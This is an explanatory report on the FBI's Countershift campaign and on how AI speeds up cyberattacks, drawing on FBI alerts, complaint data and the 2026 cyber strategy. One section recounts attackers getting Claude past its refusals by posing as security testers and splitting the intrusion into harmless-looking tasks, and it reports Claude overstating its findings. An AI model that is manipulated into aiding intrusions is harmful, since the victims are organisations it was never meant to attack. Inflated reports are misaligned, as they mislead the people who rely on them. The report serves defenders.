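# The FBI's Countershift campaign against AI-enabled cyberattacks

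## What Countershift is and who answers a cyberattack in the United States

Countershift is a 90-day campaign by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to help organisations in the United States prepare for cyberattacks that use artificial intelligence (AI), rather than a series of raids or prosecutions. The FBI launched it on 30 November 2026 and is running it through its field offices until 1 March 2027, with expertise from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The campaign pairs six changes in attackers' methods, which the FBI calls shifts, with six defensive actions, the countershifts. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026), the first press report on the campaign, quotes a statement in which FBI director Kash Patel described it as a "cyber defense and resilience campaign".

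Caputo notes that most businesses meet their local FBI office only after an attack. The bureau wants to meet them earlier, partly because it hopes to slow the growth of its caseload. This means an investigative agency would take on some work that Americans more often associate with CISA or private security firms.

### Who does what

More than one agency responds to a serious cyberattack in the United States. President Barack Obama divided the work by purpose in Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in July 2016, and that division is still in effect.

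The FBI leads "threat response", the pursuit of the attacker. The *FBI Cyber Strategy* (2026) lists its parts as investigating, collecting evidence and intelligence, identifying the attacker's other targets, and looking for chances to disrupt the operation. The directive covers "significant" incidents, roughly those likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety. The FBI can also investigate intrusions of any size under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. The law applies to both ransomware gangs and foreign intelligence services, whether the intruder typed each command or had a language model do it.

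A single break-in can be a crime, an act of espionage and a threat to national security at once. The FBI has the lead mainly because it is the only US intelligence agency with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats inside the country.

CISA, a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, leads the "asset response". Its staff help the victim protect systems the attacker has not reached, fix the vulnerability and restore service. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to act, for example to install a software fix by a set date. Private companies can decline CISA's help, and many hire a commercial incident-response firm to do the hands-on repair.

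The NSA intercepts foreign communications and contributes intelligence. It can sometimes discover a foreign group's tools or plans before any victim notices a problem, and it publishes technical advice on securing systems against them. The FBI works with both agencies to expose what it calls "pre-positioning", in which a foreign state gains access to a power grid or water system and keeps that access for use in a later crisis.

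These jobs can conflict. An investigator wants an infected server left untouched because its memory and activity logs are evidence, while the owner wants to wipe it and reopen. Standing task forces exist to settle such conflicts before an emergency. The FBI and CISA jointly chair one on ransomware (attacks in which intruders lock a victim's data and demand payment), and the FBI leads a wider investigative task force of more than 30 agencies.

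### Field offices, IC3 and the FBI's alerts

A field office is the FBI's headquarters for a region. The bureau's strategy lists 56 field offices, while press reports on Countershift give the total as 55. Before an attack, an office's job is to get to know local businesses, utilities and governments, so that a company under attack already knows which agent to call. It also passes on threat intelligence. When an investigation elsewhere uncovers evidence that an organisation is a target, or that intruders are already inside its network, the FBI contacts the organisation directly.

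After an attack, the same office investigates. The FBI's 2020 strategy summary describes squads of special agents, intelligence analysts and computer scientists in offices nationwide, and a Cyber Action Team that travels to the most complex cases. The victim supplies logs, samples of malicious code and details of any payment demand. Agents compare these with material from other cases, since a break-in that looks isolated to one hospital may be part of a campaign against twenty. Companies often hesitate to call the FBI because they fear action by regulators or lawsuits. In its 2026 strategy, the FBI says it "pursues the actor, not the victim" and limits what it collects to the crime, but this policy does not bind regulators.

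Victims can also report through the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's online service for complaints about internet crime. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) lists both field offices and IC3 as places to report an attack. FBI staff analyse the complaints for leads and for patterns that merit a public warning. An IC3 unit, the Recovery Asset Team, works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, and the FBI says it helps return hundreds of millions of dollars a year to victims.

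Warnings travel in the other direction, and their form depends on the reader. A FLASH is an alert that gives network defenders technical details of a current threat, such as the internet addresses attackers have used, the digital fingerprints of their files and the commands they tend to run. A security team can load these into its monitoring tools, block what matches, and search old logs for signs that the attackers have already broken in. The addresses and fingerprints are most useful when the FLASH is new, because they stop matching once attackers change them.

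The FBI issues public service announcements (PSAs) through IC3 to warn the general public about scams and other threats. A PSA describes the threat in ordinary language and explains how to avoid it and where to report it. For threats that concern several agencies, the FBI also writes joint cybersecurity advisories with its partners. These are usually longer, and they describe the attackers' methods and give advice on defence.

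### How an intrusion unfolds, and what AI speeds up

An attacker who targets a county water utility would usually follow the steps below, though real intruders skip some, repeat others and often bypass the early ones by buying a stolen password.

**Reconnaissance.** The attacker finds out what the utility has connected to the internet, which software it runs, who works there and which suppliers it uses. Much of this is public. For example, a job advertisement for a database administrator often names the database. The work is mostly reading and sorting, and a language model can do in minutes what might take a person days. It can also match software versions against lists of known flaws, then do the same for a hundred other utilities with little extra effort.

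**Entry.** Next the attacker needs a way in, such as a password that an employee gives up to a deceptive message, a flaw that the utility has not yet fixed, or a harmful update from a supplier the attacker has already hacked. AI can write the message in fluent English and fit it to the recipient's job, or imitate a voice on the telephone. It can also help turn the published description of a flaw into working attack code, which leaves defenders less time to install the fix. Some attackers avoid technical flaws and pose as job applicants, employees or vendors, often with AI tools, to get a real account through remote hiring or a password reset.

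The first account an attacker takes over usually gives little access. A billing clerk's login, for example, opens the billing system and little else. Attackers therefore look for privileged access, meaning control of an account that can change settings, read protected data or create other accounts. They may get it through a password left in a file, a permission that an administrator set too broadly, or another software flaw. AI helps because the task consists of reading long, tedious material (configuration files, scripts, error messages) and deciding what to try next. Once attackers have such an account, they can switch off security software and create spare accounts so they can return later.

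*FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brett Leatherman, who heads FBI Cyber, as saying in the campaign's launch video that attackers using ARTEX, an automated intrusion tool, had in some cases gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. This figure is not an average, and it doesn't show how long less successful attempts took. Even so, that pace is hard for a small organisation to handle. An attacker who starts at 11 p.m. would have privileged access before 2 a.m., when a county utility may have nobody watching the alerts. An outside warning that takes a day would come too late for that utility, though it may still protect the next victim. The FBI promises in its strategy to cut the delay between detecting a threat and notifying its partners from days to hours, and then to minutes.

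**Movement through the network.** From the first machine, the attacker moves to others, looking for the customer records or the computers that control the pumps. Security specialists call this lateral movement. The attacker often uses machine identities, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to prove their identity to one another, because activity under these identities looks like normal traffic and no employee is there to notice an odd login. AI can work out from scattered records which key opens which system, and can follow several paths at once where a person would follow them one at a time.

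**Theft or disruption.** In the final stage, the attacker copies data out, locks it for ransom, shuts down a service, or stays quiet and keeps the access for later. AI can search a large set of stolen documents for the most damaging ones and draft the ransom demand. It helps less with the rest of this stage, because connection speed still limits how fast a very large archive can be copied, and criminals still have to collect and launder the money. Defenders who miss the fast early stages may get another chance here if they monitor what leaves the network and keep backups that the intruder can't reach.

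### An assistant or an operator

The term "AI-enabled cyberattack" covers two different kinds of attack. In the simpler kind, a human attacker uses AI as an assistant. He asks a chatbot to write a message, explain an error or correct code, then decides what to do with the answer. He works faster and can attempt things beyond his training, which is what the FBI means when it writes that AI lowers the barriers to entry for less sophisticated attackers. But he still has to carry out the attack himself, and he can target only a limited number of victims in a day.

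In the other arrangement, software runs the steps itself. An agentic attack framework connects a language model to intrusion tools, such as a network scanner, a password tester and a command line. The operator names a target and a goal. The model chooses a command, the framework runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. This continues until the model reaches the goal or runs out of things to try. The operator may approve certain steps or may be away the whole time. The main limit on the number of attacks is then the cost of computing rather than the attacker's attention.

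Jones (2026), in *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks*, describes the campaign as a response to attacks in which hackers use penetration-testing frameworks to move faster than most security teams can block them. Companies pay for penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into their systems to find weaknesses, and automation makes the tests cheaper and more frequent. Criminals can use the same tools to find a way in.

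Better staff training and prompt software updates help a lot against a human using an AI assistant, since the attack still moves at roughly human speed. A plan that requires three managers to approve disconnecting a server may be too slow against a framework, however good the managers are. Countershift's advice to decide such things in advance makes most sense for attacks by frameworks.

### Why the FBI writes "super intelligence"

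Recent FBI warnings use the abbreviation "SI" where readers would expect "AI". On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order applies the new name to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which would seem to include ordinary spam filters.

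In the technology industry, by contrast, "superintelligence", normally one word, refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December of "SI-enabled campaigns" against government and other critical sectors. The FBI meant attacks that use AI, and it does not claim that attackers' tools exceed human abilities. The phrase alone could mean either that a chatbot drafted some emails or that a framework ran the whole intrusion.

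The order applies only from now on, so statutes, existing regulations and documents already in circulation keep the old term. The FBI's 2026 strategy uses "AI" throughout. Agencies have also been inconsistent in switching, and Giella found both terms on a single State Department web page. The legal definition may change too, because Trump told his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence to replace or amend the current one. For now, the two terms mean the same thing in federal documents, and anyone searching the FBI's publications on these attacks needs to try both.

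## Up to 2025: how the FBI first responded to AI-enabled crime

The FBI's early public warnings about criminal use of AI were mostly about fraud, while Countershift is mostly about break-ins. In July 2023, though, a senior FBI official told reporters on a conference call that AI had "significantly reduced some technical barriers", allowing people with little experience to write malicious code. According to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*, the official gave no examples of this and said the FBI had not yet brought an AI-related case to court.

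### AI-written phishing and cloned voices

On 8 May 2024 the FBI's San Francisco office warned of an "escalating threat" from criminals using AI to write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. The local news outlet RWC Pulse quoted the office as saying that AI helped attackers tailor each message to its recipient, with proper grammar and spelling. People could no longer rely on clumsy English to spot a scam. The office also warned about cloned voices. In a separate announcement that year, the FBI reminded the public that child sexual abuse material is illegal even when made with generative AI.

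The fullest early warning came on 3 December 2024, in the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024). The bureau's main point was that AI saves criminals time and corrects the mistakes that might give them away. It went through four kinds of material:

- **Text.** Criminals wrote messages faster, translated them into good English, filled social media with invented people and put chatbots on fraudulent websites to steer visitors towards malicious links.
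- **Images.** They made profile photographs, false driving licences and police credentials, pictures of disasters for bogus charities, and fake pornographic pictures of a victim for use in blackmail.
- **Audio.** A short clip in a relative's voice could support a plea for emergency money or a ransom demand. Some criminals also used cloned voices to get into bank accounts.
- **Video.** Criminals staged live video calls with supposed company executives or police officers, or sent clips to "prove" that an online contact was real.

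The FBI advised families to agree on a secret word that a caller would have to know. It told anyone who received a suspicious call to hang up, look up the number of the organisation the caller claimed to represent, and ring it directly. The bureau also told people to limit the pictures and recordings of themselves they put online, and never to send money to someone they had met only online or by telephone. It listed flaws to look for in AI-generated media, such as distorted hands, unrealistic teeth, wrong shadows and a lag in the voice.

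That last piece of advice soon became less reliable. The FBI repeated the list in May 2025, but by then it also warned that AI-generated content was "often difficult to identify" and that a cloned voice could sound nearly identical to the real one. The secret word and the return call are more reliable because neither depends on noticing a flaw in the fake.

### Criminals posing as senior US officials

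On 15 May 2025, the FBI warned that unknown people had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April that claimed to come from senior US officials. Many of the recipients were current or former federal and state officials, or people those officials knew. The sender started a conversation, proposed moving to another messaging service and supplied a link, which could lead to a page that stole the victim's login. A stolen account then gave the attackers a list of contacts who would trust a message from it. The bureau did not immediately respond when asked how many people had received the messages, according to Vicens (2025), in *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*.

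Seven months later, on 19 December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced the activity back to at least 2023. It also described a wider campaign, in which impostors had posed as White House staff, cabinet-level officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and their targets included officials' relatives and friends.

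The impostor usually began with a text message about a subject the victim knew well, and almost at once asked to continue on an encrypted service such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There the impostor might ask about trade policy, offer a meeting with the president, or mention that a company was considering the victim for its board. Later the impostor would ask for a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank, an introduction to someone else, or an authentication code. The code was perhaps the most useful, since it let the attackers link their own device to the victim's contact list.

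In both announcements, the FBI told people not to assume that such messages were authentic, and to confirm the sender's identity through a number or service they already trusted. It also advised them to turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and never to give the code to anyone. The attackers in this campaign used AI-generated voices, but they still had to persuade victims to act, and most of the advice would have been the same for a skilled human impersonator.

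In July 2025 the FBI also warned about fraudulent investment clubs on social media, some of which used AI-generated videos of celebrities and company heads. On 5 December it warned about "virtual kidnappings", in which criminals alter a person's photograph and send it to the family as proof that they are holding that person.

### What the complaint figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, has the newest annual figures on AI-related crime reported to the bureau. It was the first edition with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. IC3 received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and reported losses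 of about $352 million.

The table gives AI-related figures for selected crimes. The last column shows AI-related losses as a share of all losses victims reported for that crime. Business email compromise means tricking a firm into sending a payment to a criminal, often by posing as an executive. In a SIM swap, a criminal moves the victim's phone number to his own device.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses for that crime |
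|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support fraud | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| Data breach, ransomware, malware, SIM swap and botnet (combined) | 144 | $6.3m | 1.2% |

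Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the reported losses. The figures in the last row, which covers the five crimes the FBI groups as "cyber threats", are very small. IC3 recorded 16 AI-related ransomware complaints in the year, with no reported loss.

These numbers depend heavily on how IC3 applies the "AI Related" label. A complaint qualifies if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if no one has established that the criminal used AI. The label is one of IC3's "descriptors", which are tags for the tool or medium behind a crime. It becomes available only after someone has chosen a crime type. IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can add or change such details.

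The count could easily be too low, because a victim who never suspects a cloned voice has no reason to mention one. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved. The bureau also notes that its ransomware figures leave out attacks that victims report directly to a field office, and a company that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell whether a person or an AI model chose the commands.

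But the count could also be too high. Some people will blame a deepfake for an ordinary scam. A scammer who promises profits from an "AI trading" program would seem to meet the definition even if the program doesn't exist and he wrote every message himself. Where AI did play a part, IC3 counts the victim's whole loss, even though the scammer may have used AI only to polish the first email.

The crime types in the AI section also add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of the totals, although the FBI says each complaint has only one type. It does not explain the difference. The 144 complaints about cyber threats may therefore be an undercount, even without considering the attacks that nobody recognised.

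By the end of July 2025, IC3 had received more than 9,000 AI-related complaints, according to Deltaplex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI*. If that count is comparable to the full-year count, the monthly rate roughly doubled in the rest of the year. The increase could reflect more crime, more public awareness of AI, or analysts labeling older complaints as AI-related.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimate for all online crime is about seven times the FBI's total, and multiplying the FBI's $893 million figure for AI-enabled fraud by the same factor gives almost exactly $6.3 billion. The group therefore seems to have adjusted for victims who never report a fraud, but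 not for those who report one without noticing that it involved AI.

### Chinese state-backed groups and AI

FBI officials were also watching intruders who wanted access to systems rather than money. Cynthia Kaiser, then a deputy assistant director of the FBI, discussed them with Jessica Lyons of The Register on 29 April 2025 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting in San Francisco. She said groups backed by the Chinese government were trying out AI at every stage of an attack, though not necessarily succeeding at every stage. AI made them "more efficient", she said, or perhaps "a little faster".

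The FBI was tracking which countries used AI and at what points in an attack, and Kaiser said that China and criminal groups used it most broadly. According to TechSpot's summary of the interview, criminals used language models to invent business profiles and write more convincing messages to chosen targets, and attackers already inside a network used AI to map it and work out where to go next. They had not yet automated an attack from end to end, and they mostly used AI to improve parts of a campaign rather than to build advanced malware.

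Kaiser talked in the same interview about Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese state-backed groups that had broken into US infrastructure and telecommunications networks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1055*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes a note that she did not appear to link either campaign to AI tools. She said such groups got in through outdated devices and unpatched software flaws. She advised companies to block unauthorised access and then restrict what an intruder could reach. She recommended a secret word for companies too, to guard against criminals who imitate a chief executive to request a transfer.

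In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed groups were using its Gemini model as an assistant, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Iranian hackers used it to research software flaws and translate material about their targets. Chinese hackers used it to look up US military and technology organisations, and asked it for help getting deeper into networks they had already entered.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

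In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a campaign in which the model did much more. It disclosed the case on 13 November and published a full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

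The attackers had built an agentic attack framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, they pretended to be employees of a security firm carrying out a legitimate test. The framework also split the operation into small technical jobs (scan this system, check whether this password works) that looked harmless individually. Most of the tools Claude operated were ordinary open-source penetration-testing programs, and the group mainly contributed the software that connected them.

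A human chose each target. Claude then explored the target's systems, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it, and a person reviewed the findings before the attack went ahead. In one example from Anthropic, this stage took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. After approval, Claude collected passwords and keys, tested which systems each would open, and moved through the network. At one technology company, it searched databases and sorted the stolen material by intelligence value. An operator then approved what to take.

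Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

Much of the operation failed. Most of the targets had no confirmed intrusion. Claude often overstated its results, and it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic also noticed them because of their sustained activity. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, alerted affected organisations and contacted the authorities, though it does not say which authorities.

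Anthropic's account leaves room for doubt about how large a change this was. The 80 to 90% figure is the company's own estimate, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It refers to "tactical" work in the full account but to the whole campaign in the announcement. The announcement also first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The company named no victims and published none of the technical details that an FBI FLASH would include, so other defenders could neither verify the account nor look for the same attackers.

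Other observers questioned how useful the method would be to a careful spy. Uren (2025) argued in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* that speed and scale help attackers who care more about hacking everything than staying hidden, and expected Western governments to keep to slower methods. In 2026, Lawfare described the approach as "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful".

Mandiant, a security firm that responds to more than a thousand incidents a year, raised a broader doubt. In ITPro's *Foreign AI model launches may have improved trust in US AI developers*, its chief technology officer said that AI "hasn't meaningfully enabled an adversary to break into an organization". He was describing Mandiant's caseload as a whole, and one unusual campaign might not appear in it. Kaiser, who had left the FBI by then, took a middle position in March 2026. She told a conference panel that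 the main danger was still novices using such frameworks to become more effective, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

### From fraud to intrusion

Fraud against individuals was the FBI's main public concern about AI in 2024, and it still dominated the bureau's complaint figures for 2025. Automated intrusion into organisations also became a concern late in 2025. In April, Kaiser said that attackers had not automated a whole operation. By September, a state-backed group had nearly done so, with human approval at a few points.

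In 2025, the FBI's published advice on criminal use of AI was still largely for people who might answer a call or open a message. That advice may help an employee keep an impostor out, but it gives a company little help once software is already inside the network, trying stolen passwords on one system after another. Two of the alerts the FBI lists for industry that year mention AI in their titles, and both are about how organisations can secure their own AI systems.

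## January to September 2026: Operation Winter SHIELD and the FBI's cyber strategy

On 28 January 2026 the FBI launched Operation Winter SHIELD (Securing Homeland Infrastructure by Enhancing Layered Defense), a two-month publicity campaign on how organisations can keep intruders out of their networks and recover from breaches. Brett Leatherman, who had taken over the FBI's cyber division the previous summer, said in CyberScoop's *The FBI’s cyber chief is using Winter SHIELD to accelerate China prep* that the bureau had never run a media campaign like it. CISA would more usually run such a campaign, and Leatherman presented Winter SHIELD as a complement to that agency's work.

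Each week the FBI promoted one of ten actions, which MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, listed in full. In plain terms, they are:

- use login methods that resist phishing
- fix software flaws in order of risk
- replace technology on a schedule as it reaches the end of its life
- manage the risks that suppliers and other third parties bring
- protect security logs and keep them long enough to be useful
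- keep offline backups that nobody can alter, and test restoring from them
- list and protect every system that faces the internet
- strengthen checks on email senders and harmful content
- reduce administrator privileges
- rehearse the incident response plan with everyone who has a part in it

Seven of these mainly keep attackers out or limit what they can reach. The logs, backups and rehearsals help after a break-in.

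Little of the Winter SHIELD advice was new. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the ten actions closely followed recent federal advisories, and Leatherman agreed that they would surprise few people in the field. But some of the advice was more specific than "use multi-factor authentication". For example, the FBI recommended replacing login codes sent by text message with physical security keys or passkeys tied to one device. A security key responds only to the genuine website, and the employee has no texted code to read out to an impostor.

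The FBI spread the advice through local events, podcasts, appearances abroad and joint messages with security companies. At some events, it used a real breach to show what had happened to an organisation that neglected one of the ten actions. Field offices chose their own emphasis. The Honolulu office held a summit for executives who run critical infrastructure, such as power, water and telecommunications. Speakers there focused on Hawaii as a possible target for Chinese hackers, especially if China invaded Taiwan in 2027. The head of the Seattle office addressed his appeal to seaports, farms, aerospace firms and tribal communities.

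### The 99% claim and the missing results

Leatherman told CyberScoop that the ten controls matched the ways attackers got into companies in "virtually 99% or greater" of the FBI's investigations. The American Hospital Association, summarising two conversations with FBI officials after the campaign, said that roughly 95% of breaches exploit at least one of the weaknesses the ten controls address. It added that several agencies had analysed thousands of attacks to draw up the list.

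No published data appear to support either number. The FBI does not seem to have released the cases it counted, the years they cover, or the rule its analysts used to decide whether a weakness had contributed.

The claim is still plausible, mostly because the ten categories are so broad. They cover stolen passwords, unpatched servers, hacked suppliers and accounts with too many permissions, and an intruder does not have many other ways in. But FBI investigators mostly see organisations that have been hacked, and many that haven't probably have at least one of the same gaps. To find out how much an action helps, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that do and don't take it, such as hospitals that issue security keys and hospitals that still text codes to their staff.

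The available figures on the campaign's results count the FBI's own activity. Matthews (2026) reports in *What are Operation Winter Shield, Riptide?* that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress of more than 600 "engagements" through Winter SHIELD, and that all 56 field offices took part, working with organisations in 14 infrastructure sectors. An engagement could be a day with a utility's engineers or a short talk to a chamber of commerce. The written *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026) to a Senate subcommittee on 12 May does not mention the campaign, so the engagements figure may come from another hearing or from his spoken answers. In November he said the bureau had engaged more than 750 companies, but that number covers its cybersecurity work in general.

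No public data show how many organisations adopted any of the ten actions, or whether those that did had fewer break-ins. According to Matthews, Operation Riptide, a 60-day drive against cybercriminals that the FBI began in June, led to more than 200 arrests, six extraditions and the freezing or seizure of over $23 million. Prevention is harder to measure than results like these, since nobody can list the break-ins that didn't happen. But the FBI could have asked participants before and after Winter SHIELD whether they had, for example, tested their backups. Without that baseline, Countershift, which builds on Winter SHIELD, started with little evidence about which kind of outreach changes what companies do.

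### How far the campaign was about China

The CyberScoop headline suggests that Winter SHIELD was largely a way to prepare for Chinese attacks. Leatherman did name "securing 2027" as his first priority for the cyber division, by which he meant defending the country against increased Chinese hacking if a conflict over Taiwan spilled over to the United States. His other priorities were to confront adversaries more often in cyberspace and to share intelligence with companies faster.

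The FBI described the campaign more broadly. In the caption to its launch video, *Operation Winter SHIELD* (2026), the bureau promises "every American 10 steps" for staying safe online and does not mention China. In its announcement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Winter SHIELD*, it offered a "practical roadmap" for securing office computers and the systems that run industrial equipment. Leatherman cited Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into US infrastructure, but also talked about criminals who steal money and hold data for ransom.

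China was the division head's main worry and the theme of at least one local event, but the campaign covered both criminals and foreign states. The advice was largely the same for both threats, because ransomware gangs and Chinese intelligence officers can both exploit an outdated router.

### Does AI change the defence?

None of the ten actions mentions AI, which FBI officials thought was reasonable. In the spring, Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the cyber division, told a conference that criminals and foreign states were "absolutely" using AI, but that attacks still followed the same basic steps, only much faster. He advised his audience not to worry about the speed, because basic security measures would help prevent intrusions. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, gave similar advice at the same event, according to CyberScoop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world,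 security basics still matter*. Andersen said attackers were still exploiting publicly known flaws, and he pointed to a recent CISA order that required federal agencies to remove unsupported devices from the edge of their networks.

Bilnoski's argument is strongest when applied to how attackers get in. A security key blocks logins with a stolen password, and unplugging a router prevents attacks on it, whether the attacker is a person or a language model.

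Speed matters more when attackers and defenders are racing to the same flaw. A company that installs software fixes every three months has the recommended control, but it may still be exposed for weeks if attackers with AI need only days to exploit a newly published flaw. Speed also matters once an attacker is inside. Bilnoski warned that intruders had largely stopped planting easily detected malware and were moving through networks with genuine logins, so defenders should search as if the adversary had already got in. Many organisations are slow to find intruders. The American Hospital Association wrote that intruders in health care can go unnoticed for an average of 270 days, which is too long to stop an attacker who needs only hours.

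AI may also change who can attack. Briefly's *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation-state hackers*, an aggregator's summary of remarks by Leatherman, reports that generative AI lets mid-tier criminals carry out operations that once took the resources of a state. Many more people could then carry out the same kinds of attacks, and a small manufacturer that capable hackers used to ignore would have more reason to worry about its existing security gaps.

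On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a much more urgent warning. They predicted that the most advanced AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) has six signatories, including the NSA's cybersecurity director and Andersen for CISA, but none from the FBI.

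The agencies gave no evidence for the timeline. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that they cited no classified sources and that outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months. The article read the statement as a forecast that the public would have broad access to advanced hacking abilities within a year, which went further than the published text. As a reason to expect this, the article said that openly available models had usually trailed the leading companies' models by about six to eight months.

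The agencies' tone differed from the FBI's, but they recommended much the same defences. They asked leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, replace unsupported technology, tighten control of accounts and rehearse for incidents. They conceded that these actions were "not new", and wrote that success would come from "getting the basics right". The June advice was consistent with Andersen's position at the spring conference.

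The Five Eyes agencies differed from Bilnoski mainly in thinking that an organisation must still worry about speed once it has the basics in place. They told boards to assume that breaches would occur, to check that controls would work during a real incident, and to reconsider old compromises, such as delaying a fix because installing it would interrupt work. They also urged defenders to use AI, which Winter SHIELD's ten actions did not cover.

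By September, FBI officials were giving advice that fitted both views. Bilnoski still maintained that defences that would have stopped past attacks would also stop those of the next 18 months. At the same conference, his colleague Colleen Ferranti said that organisations could no longer install fixes once a quarter and had to do so continuously, starting with the riskiest flaws. CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* reports both remarks. "Fix software flaws" was already one of the ten actions, but Ferranti was asking for it to be done more often. For a small company with one IT employee, that may be a bigger change than adding an eleventh action.

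Bilnoski also said at the time that AI-enabled attacks were having a measurable effect, and cited the new AI section of the IC3 annual report. The figures in that section are mostly about fraud, so they are weak support for a claim about break-ins.

### The strategy of 9 September

The day after those remarks, Leatherman released the 17-page *FBI Cyber Strategy* at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. The Record's *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* calls it the bureau's first public cybersecurity strategy and reports that earlier ones were classified or largely the work of individual units. However, the FBI had publicly outlined a "new cyber strategy" in 2020.

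The FBI arranged the 2026 document under four headings, which it calls pillars, with 14 objectives:

| Pillar | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Investigate, disrupt and impose cost on adversaries | Investigate intrusions; give priority to joint, sequenced operations; establish who is responsible |
| Support victims | Share threat intelligence urgently; engage quickly after incidents; provide specialised capabilities; make reporting easier |
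| Increase impact through partnerships | Share intelligence that partners can act on; work with other US agencies and allies; join forces with companies |
| Enhance the FBI's cyber capabilities | Recruit and keep staff; develop expertise; adopt new technical tools; use AI to scale operations |

In a sequenced operation, the FBI and its partners time actions such as arrests, seizures and technical takedowns to do more combined damage to the adversary. The bureau has carried out 50 since the start of 2025, according to The Record. In one, it worked with Microsoft to dismantle the infrastructure behind the Lumma malware. Many hackers live in countries that will not extradite them, so the FBI also targets their servers, money and tools. Leatherman said the largest joint operations had happened about half a dozen times a year, and that he wanted them to become routine.

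The objectives on victims are more relevant to Countershift. MeriTalk reports that the FBI plans to send threat intelligence automatically to owners of critical infrastructure and to trusted companies. Automation would be important to meeting the bureau's promise to warn partners within minutes, because an analyst can't write and circulate a bulletin that fast. The FBI also plans to designate a specialist in every field office for industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as pumps and power lines.

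The strategy also aims to make reporting easier for companies. FBI officials told the law firm Barnes & Thornburg that prompt reports help the FBI develop and share keys for unlocking data that ransomware has encrypted.

Leatherman told reporters that staff were still working on a plan to implement the strategy and had no deadline for it. The separate teams for China, Russia, criminal gangs and other threats will write their own plans, most of them classified. The cyber division will judge success by the same measures as the rest of the bureau, such as arrests, money recovered and victims engaged, none of which would show whether a water utility had become harder to hack.

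Leatherman cited a dip in ransomware payments as a sign of progress. But Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025 and that the median payment more than tripled to about $60,000, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Payments could still have dipped if a smaller share of victims paid, but then the dip would be weak evidence that attackers were getting in less often.

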